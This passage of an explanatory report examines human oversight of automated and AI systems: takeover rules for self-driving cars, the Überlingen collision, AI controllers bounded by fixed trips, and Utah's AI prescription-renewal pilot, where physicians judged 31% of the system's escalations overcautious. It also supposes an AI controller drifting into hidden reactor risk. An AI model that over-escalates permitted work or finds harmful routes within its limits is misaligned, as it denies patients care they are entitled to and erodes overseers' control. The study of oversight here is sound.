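The regulation also has triggers for the driver's condition. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also check for at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it must warn the driver, then issue the request within 15 seconds. If a driver passed out just after the last sign, 55 seconds could therefore pass before the car began its manoeuvre, even if it began at the earliest moment allowed. At 130 km/h, the car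 would travel about 2 kilometres in that time. It would still be driving itself, so the delay matters mainly if something arises that the system can't handle.

Drivers can override the system by steering or braking. Steering has to exceed a threshold of force and duration, so that a nudge of the wheel doesn't trigger an override. But the system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision.

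These requirements bind the manufacturer, while other rules govern the driver's conduct. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, requires a driver to take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system is outside its intended use. The first trigger is easy to check from the car's data recorder. The second depends on what the driver should have noticed, so a court would have to judge it afterwards.

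### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. However, under a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It is a separate regulation, so it does not by itself change the 4-second and 10-second limits in Regulation 157.

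The new rules put less weight on fixed numbers. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

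The UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) recognise two kinds of system, and only one uses takeover requests. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, only that kind needs a "fallback user" who can resume control. The system must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a lower-risk condition if nobody responds. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by the engineering body SAE to clarify the accompanying guidance, adds that having a fallback user does not justify a lower standard. Both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe location once they leave their operating limits.

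A safety case can address dangers that no fixed time covers, and it lets a manufacturer give drivers more than 10 seconds where they need it. It is also much harder to check, because an inspector can time a takeover request on a test track but has to weigh an argument about whether the driver will be ready. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but treats them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

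Countries will also apply the rules differently. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is expected to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon, and Japan and South Korea are likely to follow. The United States does not automatically adopt UN regulations, though its road-safety agency has asked for public comment on the companion global text.

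### When pilots must obey the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, it issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds.

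On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was alone and covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tu-154 to descend. Seconds later, the Tu-154's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, while the 757's system told its crew to descend. The 757 crew followed their system, but the Tu-154 crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

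German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tu-154 crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. They also criticised the incomplete and partly contradictory rules for using the system. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning, for example, takes precedence.

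This rule makes sense because the controller's radar picture updated only every few seconds, the controller did not know what the two systems had told the crews, and the crews had no time to work out who was right. An override by one crew also undermines the other crew's correct response, so a needless override can be as deadly as failing to override when necessary.

The case for obeying collision-avoidance advisories rests on a narrow task, a long record of use and a human with worse information, so Überlingen does not show that machines should generally prevail. The software then in use did not reliably reverse its advisories when one aircraft ignored them, though engineers later improved this. A similar ban on overriding the insulin program would be a mistake, because the nurse has hours to decide and may have information the program lacks.

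### Machine learning inside fixed limits

In process plants, machine learning has mostly entered the first layer. In 2022 a reinforcement-learning system from the Japanese company Yokogawa, which learns by trial and error in simulation, controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such systems were running in a Saudi Aramco gas plant. The trip layer remains conventional. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advised against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

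Robotics has a similar split. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets limits on speed, distance from people and contact force. These apply whether a programmer specified the movement or a learned model generated it. Google DeepMind's 2025 Gemini Robotics models turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements, and the company pairs them with conventional low-level safety controllers.

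Fixed limits can still catch many of these systems' errors, because a trip responds the same way whether the temperature reached 105°C through a bad AI decision, a stuck valve or a careless operator. Engineers can also test a trip by feeding in a false reading and watching the shutoff valve close, which is far easier than testing every decision an AI controller might make.

But the risk of an accident also depends on how often the plant needs these layers. If an AI controller let the temperature run away once a year instead of once in ten years, the same operator and the same trip would allow a dangerous temperature once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. Companies have published little about how often their alarms and trips act under AI control. A plant that counts these events would have good evidence for suspending a controller long before an accident.

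### Harm inside the limits

A fixed limit doesn't detect dangers that its designers didn't measure. Suppose the AI controller learns to run the reactor slightly cool while feeding material in quickly. The temperature stays well below 90°C and the controller crosses no limit, but unreacted material builds up. When the reaction takes off, the temperature rises at 2°C a minute instead of 1°C. The alarm still sounds at the right temperature, but the operator has seven and a half minutes to respond instead of 15.

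A robot can also cause harm without exceeding any limit on speed or force, for example by mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The insulin program's three dose increases in eight days are a milder case, since each dose was within the doctor's limits.

Even moving to a safe state can do harm if the system misreads the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

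Engineers can respond by adding limits. The plant could cap the amount of unreacted material, and a hospital could cap the total change in dose over a week. These limits would catch the two examples above, but only because someone had thought of those dangers. Every new limit also adds needless interventions, and even where a safe state exists, shutting down and restarting a plant carries its own risks. Fixed limits therefore work best against known dangers with a measurable warning sign. An AI controller that finds new ways to run a process is likely to produce some dangers that no limit covers, so the operator still needs the power to override it when no alarm has sounded.

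### California's attempt to require approval

Another way to deal with harm that occurs while a system is within its limits is to have a human approve every action. California's Senate Bill 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required this of state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure such as dams, power and water systems. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), an early version declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans for critical infrastructure. The last version instead required a human to monitor the system in real time and approve each proposed action before it happened.

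The bill made a large exception: if an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. The systems most likely to qualify are those that act too fast for a human to approve each step. A chemical plant would use an automatic trip for such fast processes, but the bill did not require one, or specify when a human should reject an action. An earlier draft would have required organisations to report any AI failure that needed manual intervention to prevent harm. Those reports would have provided rare data on necessary overrides, but the later text dropped the requirement.

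LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records a 37–0 Senate vote for the bill in June 2025 and a 15–0 vote in an Assembly committee that July. The bill then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which postponed a hearing in August 2025 and held the bill on 13 August 2026. By then, the bill's 1 July 2026 deadline for agencies to comply had passed. The bill died when the two-year legislative session ended.

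McNerney tried again in February 2026 with a narrower bill on electricity and gas (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). According to *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the bill would have required utilities to let qualified staff override or modify automated decisions, and set standards for when a human had to review and approve them. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's inactive file on 28 May at McNerney's request.

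## Intervention triggers in clinical systems

Clinical triggers usually combine measurements, answers to questions and dates, because patients have no single reading that rises before most kinds of harm, as a reactor's temperature does. A pilot in Utah uses all three. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been processing requests to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

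Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescription renewals, so the state agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the state can suspend the system whenever it chooses, but it is required to do so in far fewer cases. The agreement lapses if Doctronic breaches its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the breach, but no error rate or injury ends it automatically.

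### The permitted drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes:

| Class | Drugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | ibuprofen, albuterol, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | lisinopril, atorvastatin, flecainide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | contraceptives, estradiol |
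| Metabolic | 12 | metformin, glipizide, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | tamsulosin, finasteride |
| Anti-clotting | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel |

The AI system may renew the listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

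That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The memo itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and doctors usually check thyroid levels in patients who take levothyroxine, yet both drugs are on the list. The list also includes glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can lower blood sugar too much in someone who is eating less. So the danger the nurse faces with the insulin program can also arise in Utah, even though the AI system there can't renew insulin.

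### Checks and escalation

A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI system matches the name and reads the drug and dose. If it can't, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support.
3. The AI system searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
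4. It asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also covers side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and any laboratory tests that should have taken place.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to one. The AI system must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". A separate monitoring program looks for medication errors, dangerous interactions and signs of deterioration, and alerts a physician immediately if it finds any.

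An auditor could check whether the Surescripts trigger worked, but not the complexity trigger, because the agreement gives no values for its thresholds. Another Utah pilot, by the company Legion Health, has more specific triggers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, Legion's system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

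In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed similarly detailed rules for Doctronic's riskier drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI system would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about day 90. Long-term prednisone would require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

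Like the alarm records of a chemical plant, these proposals have a stated trigger and response. The questions still depend on what patients notice and report, and someone can bleed internally without knowing it. The dates and laboratory tests work even when the patient feels well.

### From review to sampling

Physicians check the AI system's work in three phases. In phase one, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. On Liu and Liu's scale this is A2, because a human authorises each case. The system becomes autonomous in phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients. It sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

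Accounts differ on how long phase one lasts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, not per category, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it the same way.

The state has since changed the rule to something close to Fortune's version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The threshold in the agreement was based on patients, but the new one is based on prescriptions, so someone who renews four drugs can count four times.

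The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI system and how often patients and pharmacists escalate. It sets no thresholds for these measures, so the office has to judge whether 85% physician agreement, for example, is good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

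The published figures are percentages, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI system recommended 720 renewals. Physicians agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on about 65.
- It escalated 280 requests. Physicians thought about 193 of these escalations appropriate and about 87 overcautious.

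If the sample had been 250 requests, the 91% agreement rate would have been based on 180 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly have been between 86% and 94%.

A second physician looked at the cases where the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. This figure favors the AI system because only disagreements got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also examined the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have questioned some. Utah officials made a fairer comparison in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, where they reported that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other.

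The reviews have two other limitations. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic benefits if the system advances to phase two. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI system had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they would not have known that anything was missing. Like the shared errors in the earlier worked example, such a mistake produces no disagreement.

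Utah has started an independent evaluation, and an outside team has attacked Doctronic's system to find weaknesses. The team found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. About three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most.

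In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later that year. At that point, the only publication about its technology was a paper by the company's scientists comparing the AI system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent-care cases involve different decisions from renewals.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Whether it should depends on how many renewals a looser setting would wrongly approve, and for which drugs. Suppose the change removed 60 of the 87 needless escalations but also approved 3 of the 193 cases that deserved a physician's attention. It would be worthwhile only if missing a justified escalation were less than 20 times as bad as making a needless one. That seems likely for a vitamin supplement but not for apixaban,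 so a separate setting for each drug class would make more sense than one for the whole list. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce the system's overcaution.

### What 250 reviews can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of r that solves

(1 − r)^250 = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 1.2%. (This is a looser test than the 99% intervals used earlier for suspension.) Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. At 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors. If the 1,000 cases in phase two also contained no serious error, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 errors in 20,000.

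A system that made a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of getting through 250 reviews without one. Phase one can therefore detect a clearly bad system, but it can't show that a system is safe enough for common use.

The change to counting by medication group matters because the original 250 cases could have included very few from some groups. If patients had requested all 192 drugs equally often, only six or seven of those cases would have involved an anti-clotting drug. Seven cases without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of 35%. Under the new rule, physicians review 250 cases in each group. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement, physicians will complete 2,250 reviews before the whole list reaches phase two.

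These limits assume that the system stays the same. The agreement provides for regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes, and Oskowitz's tuning would also change how the system decides. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. After a change that affects renewal decisions, the earlier 250 reviews are weaker evidence, and physicians should probably review a new batch before release.

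Sampling in phase three is even weaker. If the AI system made 10 serious errors in a month, a 5% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Even when a sample catches an error, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. Monthly sampling is better suited to deciding whether to suspend the system than to correcting individual renewals.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

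On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state immediately suspend the pilot. It complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires reassessment to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works, and that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in a letter to the board's chair, adding that a refill request can be a chance to identify a worsening condition.

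The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care (what competent clinicians would do). It added that the AI system's questions mirror a clinician's assessment and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

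The reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not resolve the board's concern about the later phases, when no physician will see a renewal before the patient does. The promise to act on missed benchmarks is also weak as long as the agreement sets no pass marks.

A full health record would show the AI system recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital discharges that Surescripts does not. The May memo argues that many human prescribers lack such records too. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill from a dispensing record alone. But the memo acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and that an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledges that missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

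The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring either a retrieved health record or a free video visit before any renewal. It rejected the requirement partly because, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them.

That compromise seems reasonable for low-risk drugs, since going without a needed drug is also dangerous. For the riskiest drugs, the laboratory tests and visits the memo proposes would bring back much of the requirement it rejected. This division is probably right, because the value of a record depends on the drug.

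The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. The office says any continuation would be its own decision, not an automatic renewal. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the program after the board's protest, but the report does not establish whether the state extended the agreement.

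### Numeric triggers in newer pilots

In October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Nolla Health will go further than Doctronic by choosing a new treatment itself, though only from a short list of acne creams and gels.

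Nolla's system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. According to HealthDay, a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, and for the next 400 weekly after release. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

Under the state's FAQ, physicians in pilots of this kind may move to retrospective review only after the AI system agrees with them in at least 95% of cases and misses no "hard stops", the conditions that force it to block or escalate. Whether Doctronic's system would meet the 95% threshold depends on how agreement is defined. Its agreement rate was 91% based on the first physician's opinion and 97% if either physician's approval counted.

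The rule on hard stops also depends on how many occur. If 5% of 300 patients have one, the system encounters only 15 hard stops. A system that catches all 15 could still miss 18% of hard stops in the long run. Testers could get better evidence faster by running the system on hundreds of invented patients who all have a hard stop.

These pilots also have an automatic trigger for suspension. The company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Each report triggers an immediate pause in the system's autonomous work, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Because the trigger is clear, nobody has to debate suspension while patients are at risk.

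### Eye screening and insulin pumps

US regulators have authorised some autonomous devices for routine use, and these return control to humans for narrower reasons than Doctronic's system does. In 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the regulators authorised. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina, in photographs that staff take at an ordinary clinic.

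If the images are too poor, the device gives no result and the operator tries again, using drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. If that fails, or if the result is positive, the patient goes to an eye specialist. A patient with a negative result returns for another test in 12 months. The instructions exclude people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, so the clinic has to refer them without relying on the device.

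In the trial that led to authorisation, the device detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 13 and needlessly refer about 90. Specialists would catch the needless referrals, but nobody checks the negative results, and the clinic staff are not trained to read retinal images. The main protection for the 13 is the next annual test, which is adequate only because the disease usually progresses slowly.

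An insulin pump has less time. The MiniMed 670G, which regulators approved in 2016, adjusts background insulin every few minutes using a glucose sensor. Its automatic mode hands control back in any of these situations:

- Glucose stays above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. The system aims for 120.
- The pump delivers its maximum rate for four hours, or its minimum rate for two and a half.
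- The pump stops receiving reliable sensor readings.

In some of these cases, the pump first delivers a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. If the user does not resolve the problem, the pump returns to background rates that the user and their doctor set in advance, so the patient still gets insulin.

The delivery limits monitor the pump's behaviour as well as the patient's glucose. A pump that has delivered its maximum for four hours is not controlling glucose as intended, perhaps because the tubing leaks or the sensor is wrong. Requiring the nurse to phone the patient after repeated dose increases would apply the same idea to the insulin program.

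The 670G also handed back control too often. In follow-up studies, roughly a third of users gave up its automatic mode within a year, and many blamed the alarms and repeated requests for finger-prick tests. The manufacturer's later 780G no longer exits automatic mode when glucose is high, and it allows longer periods at the insulin delivery limits. Its users spend far more time in automatic mode.

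### Suspending an agent while correction is still possible

Utah's automatic pause begins after a severe event, when at least one patient may already have been hurt. Under a 2026 proposal, an AI agent's permissions would be suspended automatically at an earlier point, while its mistakes can still be corrected. Like a plant alarm, the suspension must come early enough for people to find and correct the mistake before the harm becomes permanent.

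Prednisone is a hard case for intervention triggers because the treatment becomes harder to reverse as it continues. The drug suppresses the body's production of cortisol, a vital hormone. A doctor can usually stop it at once after a week or two, but after longer use has to reduce the dose gradually, sometimes over months.

Suppose an AI agent renews prednisone for a patient whose doctor meant to stop it, and the error is simple to correct until day 14. A physician needs two days to see the alert, three to reach the original prescriber and one to reach the patient. Because these steps take six days, the agent's permission must lapse by day 8.

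By itself, this would achieve little in Utah, because suspending the agent only prevents the next renewal, and the patient may already have a 90-day supply at home. For the proposal to work, the first supply must run out while correction is still simple, so in this example the agent could dispense at most 14 days of tablets. The memo's 30-day first supply for anti-clotting drugs follows the same logic. A monthly sample could easily come too late for a simple correction.

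Suspension can also cause harm directly. If the agent loses its permissions, a patient who rightly takes prednisone long term can run out and become dangerously ill. The agent would need a fallback equivalent to the pump's preset rate, such as a physician who can authorise a short bridging supply the same day. If that physician is unavailable, the automatic suspension may be more dangerous than a doubtful renewal.

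In many treatments, harm becomes permanent gradually rather than on a particular day. Suppose the harm from a wrong renewal equals the cost of 1,000 physician checks, and 0.5% of it becomes permanent each day. After 90 days, 45% is permanent, equal to 450 checks. A check on the first day is then worthwhile if the chance that the renewal is wrong exceeds 1 in 450, or about 0.22%. Even 1,250 reviews without a serious error cannot rule out an error rate of 0.24%, which is above this threshold. On these invented figures, a cautious regulator would therefore keep physicians reviewing every renewal of this drug before release.

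Waiting until day 10 would make sense only if useful evidence, such as a blood test result, were due by then. Otherwise, the later check takes as much work and prevents less harm. For a treatment that gets steadily harder to reverse, a countdown to suspension is therefore mainly useful when new evidence is due on a known date.

An AI system that has misjudged a patient may also misjudge how reversible a treatment is, so physicians and pharmacists should set limits for each drug in advance. The memo's visits at days 60 and 90 are such limits, because the AI system's authority to renew expires unless a physician has seen the patient. A patient could still deteriorate in the second week, so the AI system would also need to ask about symptoms, and the patient would need a quick way to reach a physician.

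## Departure from professional practice as the test

A hospital that cannot measure error rates or agree on the harms can still compare an AI system's actions with what competent clinicians do. Courts have judged doctors this way for generations, and Utah appealed to the same idea when it said its prescription pilot met the standard of care. Under this kind of test, a deviation standard, conduct fails if it departs from accepted practice, regardless of what a calculation of costs would show.

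Courts apply deviation standards to people, usually after someone has been harmed. A hospital that uses one as an override rule must apply it to the AI system's action while a supervisor can still stop it. The rule then depends on how far an action must depart from accepted practice to count as a deviation, and legal systems set that threshold differently.

### Bolam and Bolitho

The English test comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time differed on whether to take those precautions. The hospital won because a doctor is not negligent in following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

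In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), a child had died after a hospital failed to insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, found for the hospital but added a requirement that expert opinion have a logical basis. In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 1999 case in which a decision not to refer a patient did not meet this requirement, because even a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible.

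Together, the two cases give the rule that a supervisor must override an action if no responsible body of practitioners would accept it, or if the reasons for accepting it are illogical.

English courts also treat clinical guidelines, especially those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), as evidence of responsible practice. A doctor may depart from them but must explain why. This suggests a milder rule for AI, under which the supervisor must find a good reason for a departure before letting it stand.

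### Customary practice in the United States

American courts traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care. In most trades, following custom is evidence of care but is not conclusive. According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, doctors worked under the same rule in 1900 but gained a special privilege as their status rose. Juries could then decide only whether a doctor had deviated from custom, not whether the custom itself was reasonable (Choi, 2024, *AI Malpractice*).

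As an override rule, this test would require the supervisor to stop anything that most practitioners would not do. An exception for "two schools of thought" protects a treatment that only a minority of the profession supports, provided that experts really do dispute which treatment is better. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes this exception as a powerful defence.

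The privilege has been shrinking since the 1970s. By 2000, according to Peters, 12 states had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence state courts, finalised a new standard. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs this standard but does not determine it. Under it, reasonable care is what a doctor's peers regard as competent, so a jury can find that a common practice falls short. States can ignore the new standard, however, and Aaron, Robertson and King expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now (*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025).

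### Substantial departure

A much more deferential test comes from a constitutional case, Youngberg v. Romeo (1982). Nicholas Romeo, who had a profound intellectual disability, was injured dozens of times in a Pennsylvania state institution, and his mother sued the officials in charge. The US Supreme Court held that he had a right to reasonable safety, but that courts should presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid. Officials are liable only for "such a substantial departure from accepted professional judgment, practice, or standards" that they evidently did not use professional judgement at all.

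A supervisor following this test would override only actions so extreme that they look like malfunctions, such as a dose with a misplaced decimal point. The Court was interpreting the Constitution, and ordinary malpractice law can demand more. The Court also reserved the presumption for people with relevant education, training or experience. A hospital that extended it to software would give an AI system the benefit of the doubt without the reason the Court had for giving it to people.

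### The Learned Hand formula

The main alternative to using custom as the test comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a tug at sea had no working radio and missed storm warnings. Many tugs carried no radio, but a set was cheap, and Hand ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Hand later put the reasoning into algebra in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

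B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. For an AI system, B is the expected loss from an override and PL the expected harm it prevents. This is the cost-based threshold again, with (1 − p)F + c as B and pM as PL.

A court can use this reasoning against an entire profession. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have given a patient a cheap pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. About one in 25,000 people that young had the disease. At a hypothetical price of $10 per test, finding one case would cost $250,000, so the ruling makes sense only if saving one person's sight is worth more than that. Froomkin and colleagues note that no other court followed the decision directly.

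English judges weigh the same factors without using the formula, which Berz treats as a heuristic, not a legal test. The same weighing can also bear on whether to suspend an AI system. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball outside the ground, because balls so rarely travelled that far. Berz suggests that a court could likewise excuse a hospital for keeping a beneficial AI system in use despite a small known risk. Repeated failures of the same kind would weaken that defence, since the hospital could have foreseen the next one.

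### One dose under each standard

Suppose an AI system sets chemotherapy doses for ovarian cancer and sends them to the pharmacy unless an oncologist steps in. The guideline dose is 900 mg every three weeks. For one patient, the system orders 1,200 mg. Most oncologists would give her 900 mg, but several respected centres give 1,200 mg to patients with fast-growing tumours, based on one trial. The last column of the table shows what would change if the system had ordered 4,500 mg, which no centre uses.

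| Standard | The oncologist must override if | 1,200 mg | 4,500 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| US custom | most practitioners would not give the dose | Yes, unless the minority counts as a school of thought | Yes |
| Bolam | no responsible body of practitioners accepts it | No | Yes |
| Bolitho | no such body accepts it, or its reasons are illogical | Only if the trial doesn't fit this patient | Yes |
| Competent care (2024) | peers would not regard it as competent | Probably not | Yes |
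| Youngberg | it cannot reflect professional judgement | No | Probably |
| Learned Hand | leaving it does more expected harm than overriding it | Depends on the harms | Almost certainly |

The tests give the same answer for the extreme dose but different answers for the moderate one, which is the harder decision in practice. Bolitho can change the answer if the trial excluded people with weak kidneys and this patient has them. The minority would still be respectable, but its reasons would not apply to her.

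Under the Bolam test, a supervisor must override an AI system only when no responsible body of professional opinion would support its choice. If responsible opinion supports both 1,200 mg and 900 mg of a drug, an oncologist may reduce the system's 1,200 mg dose to 900 mg but does not have to.

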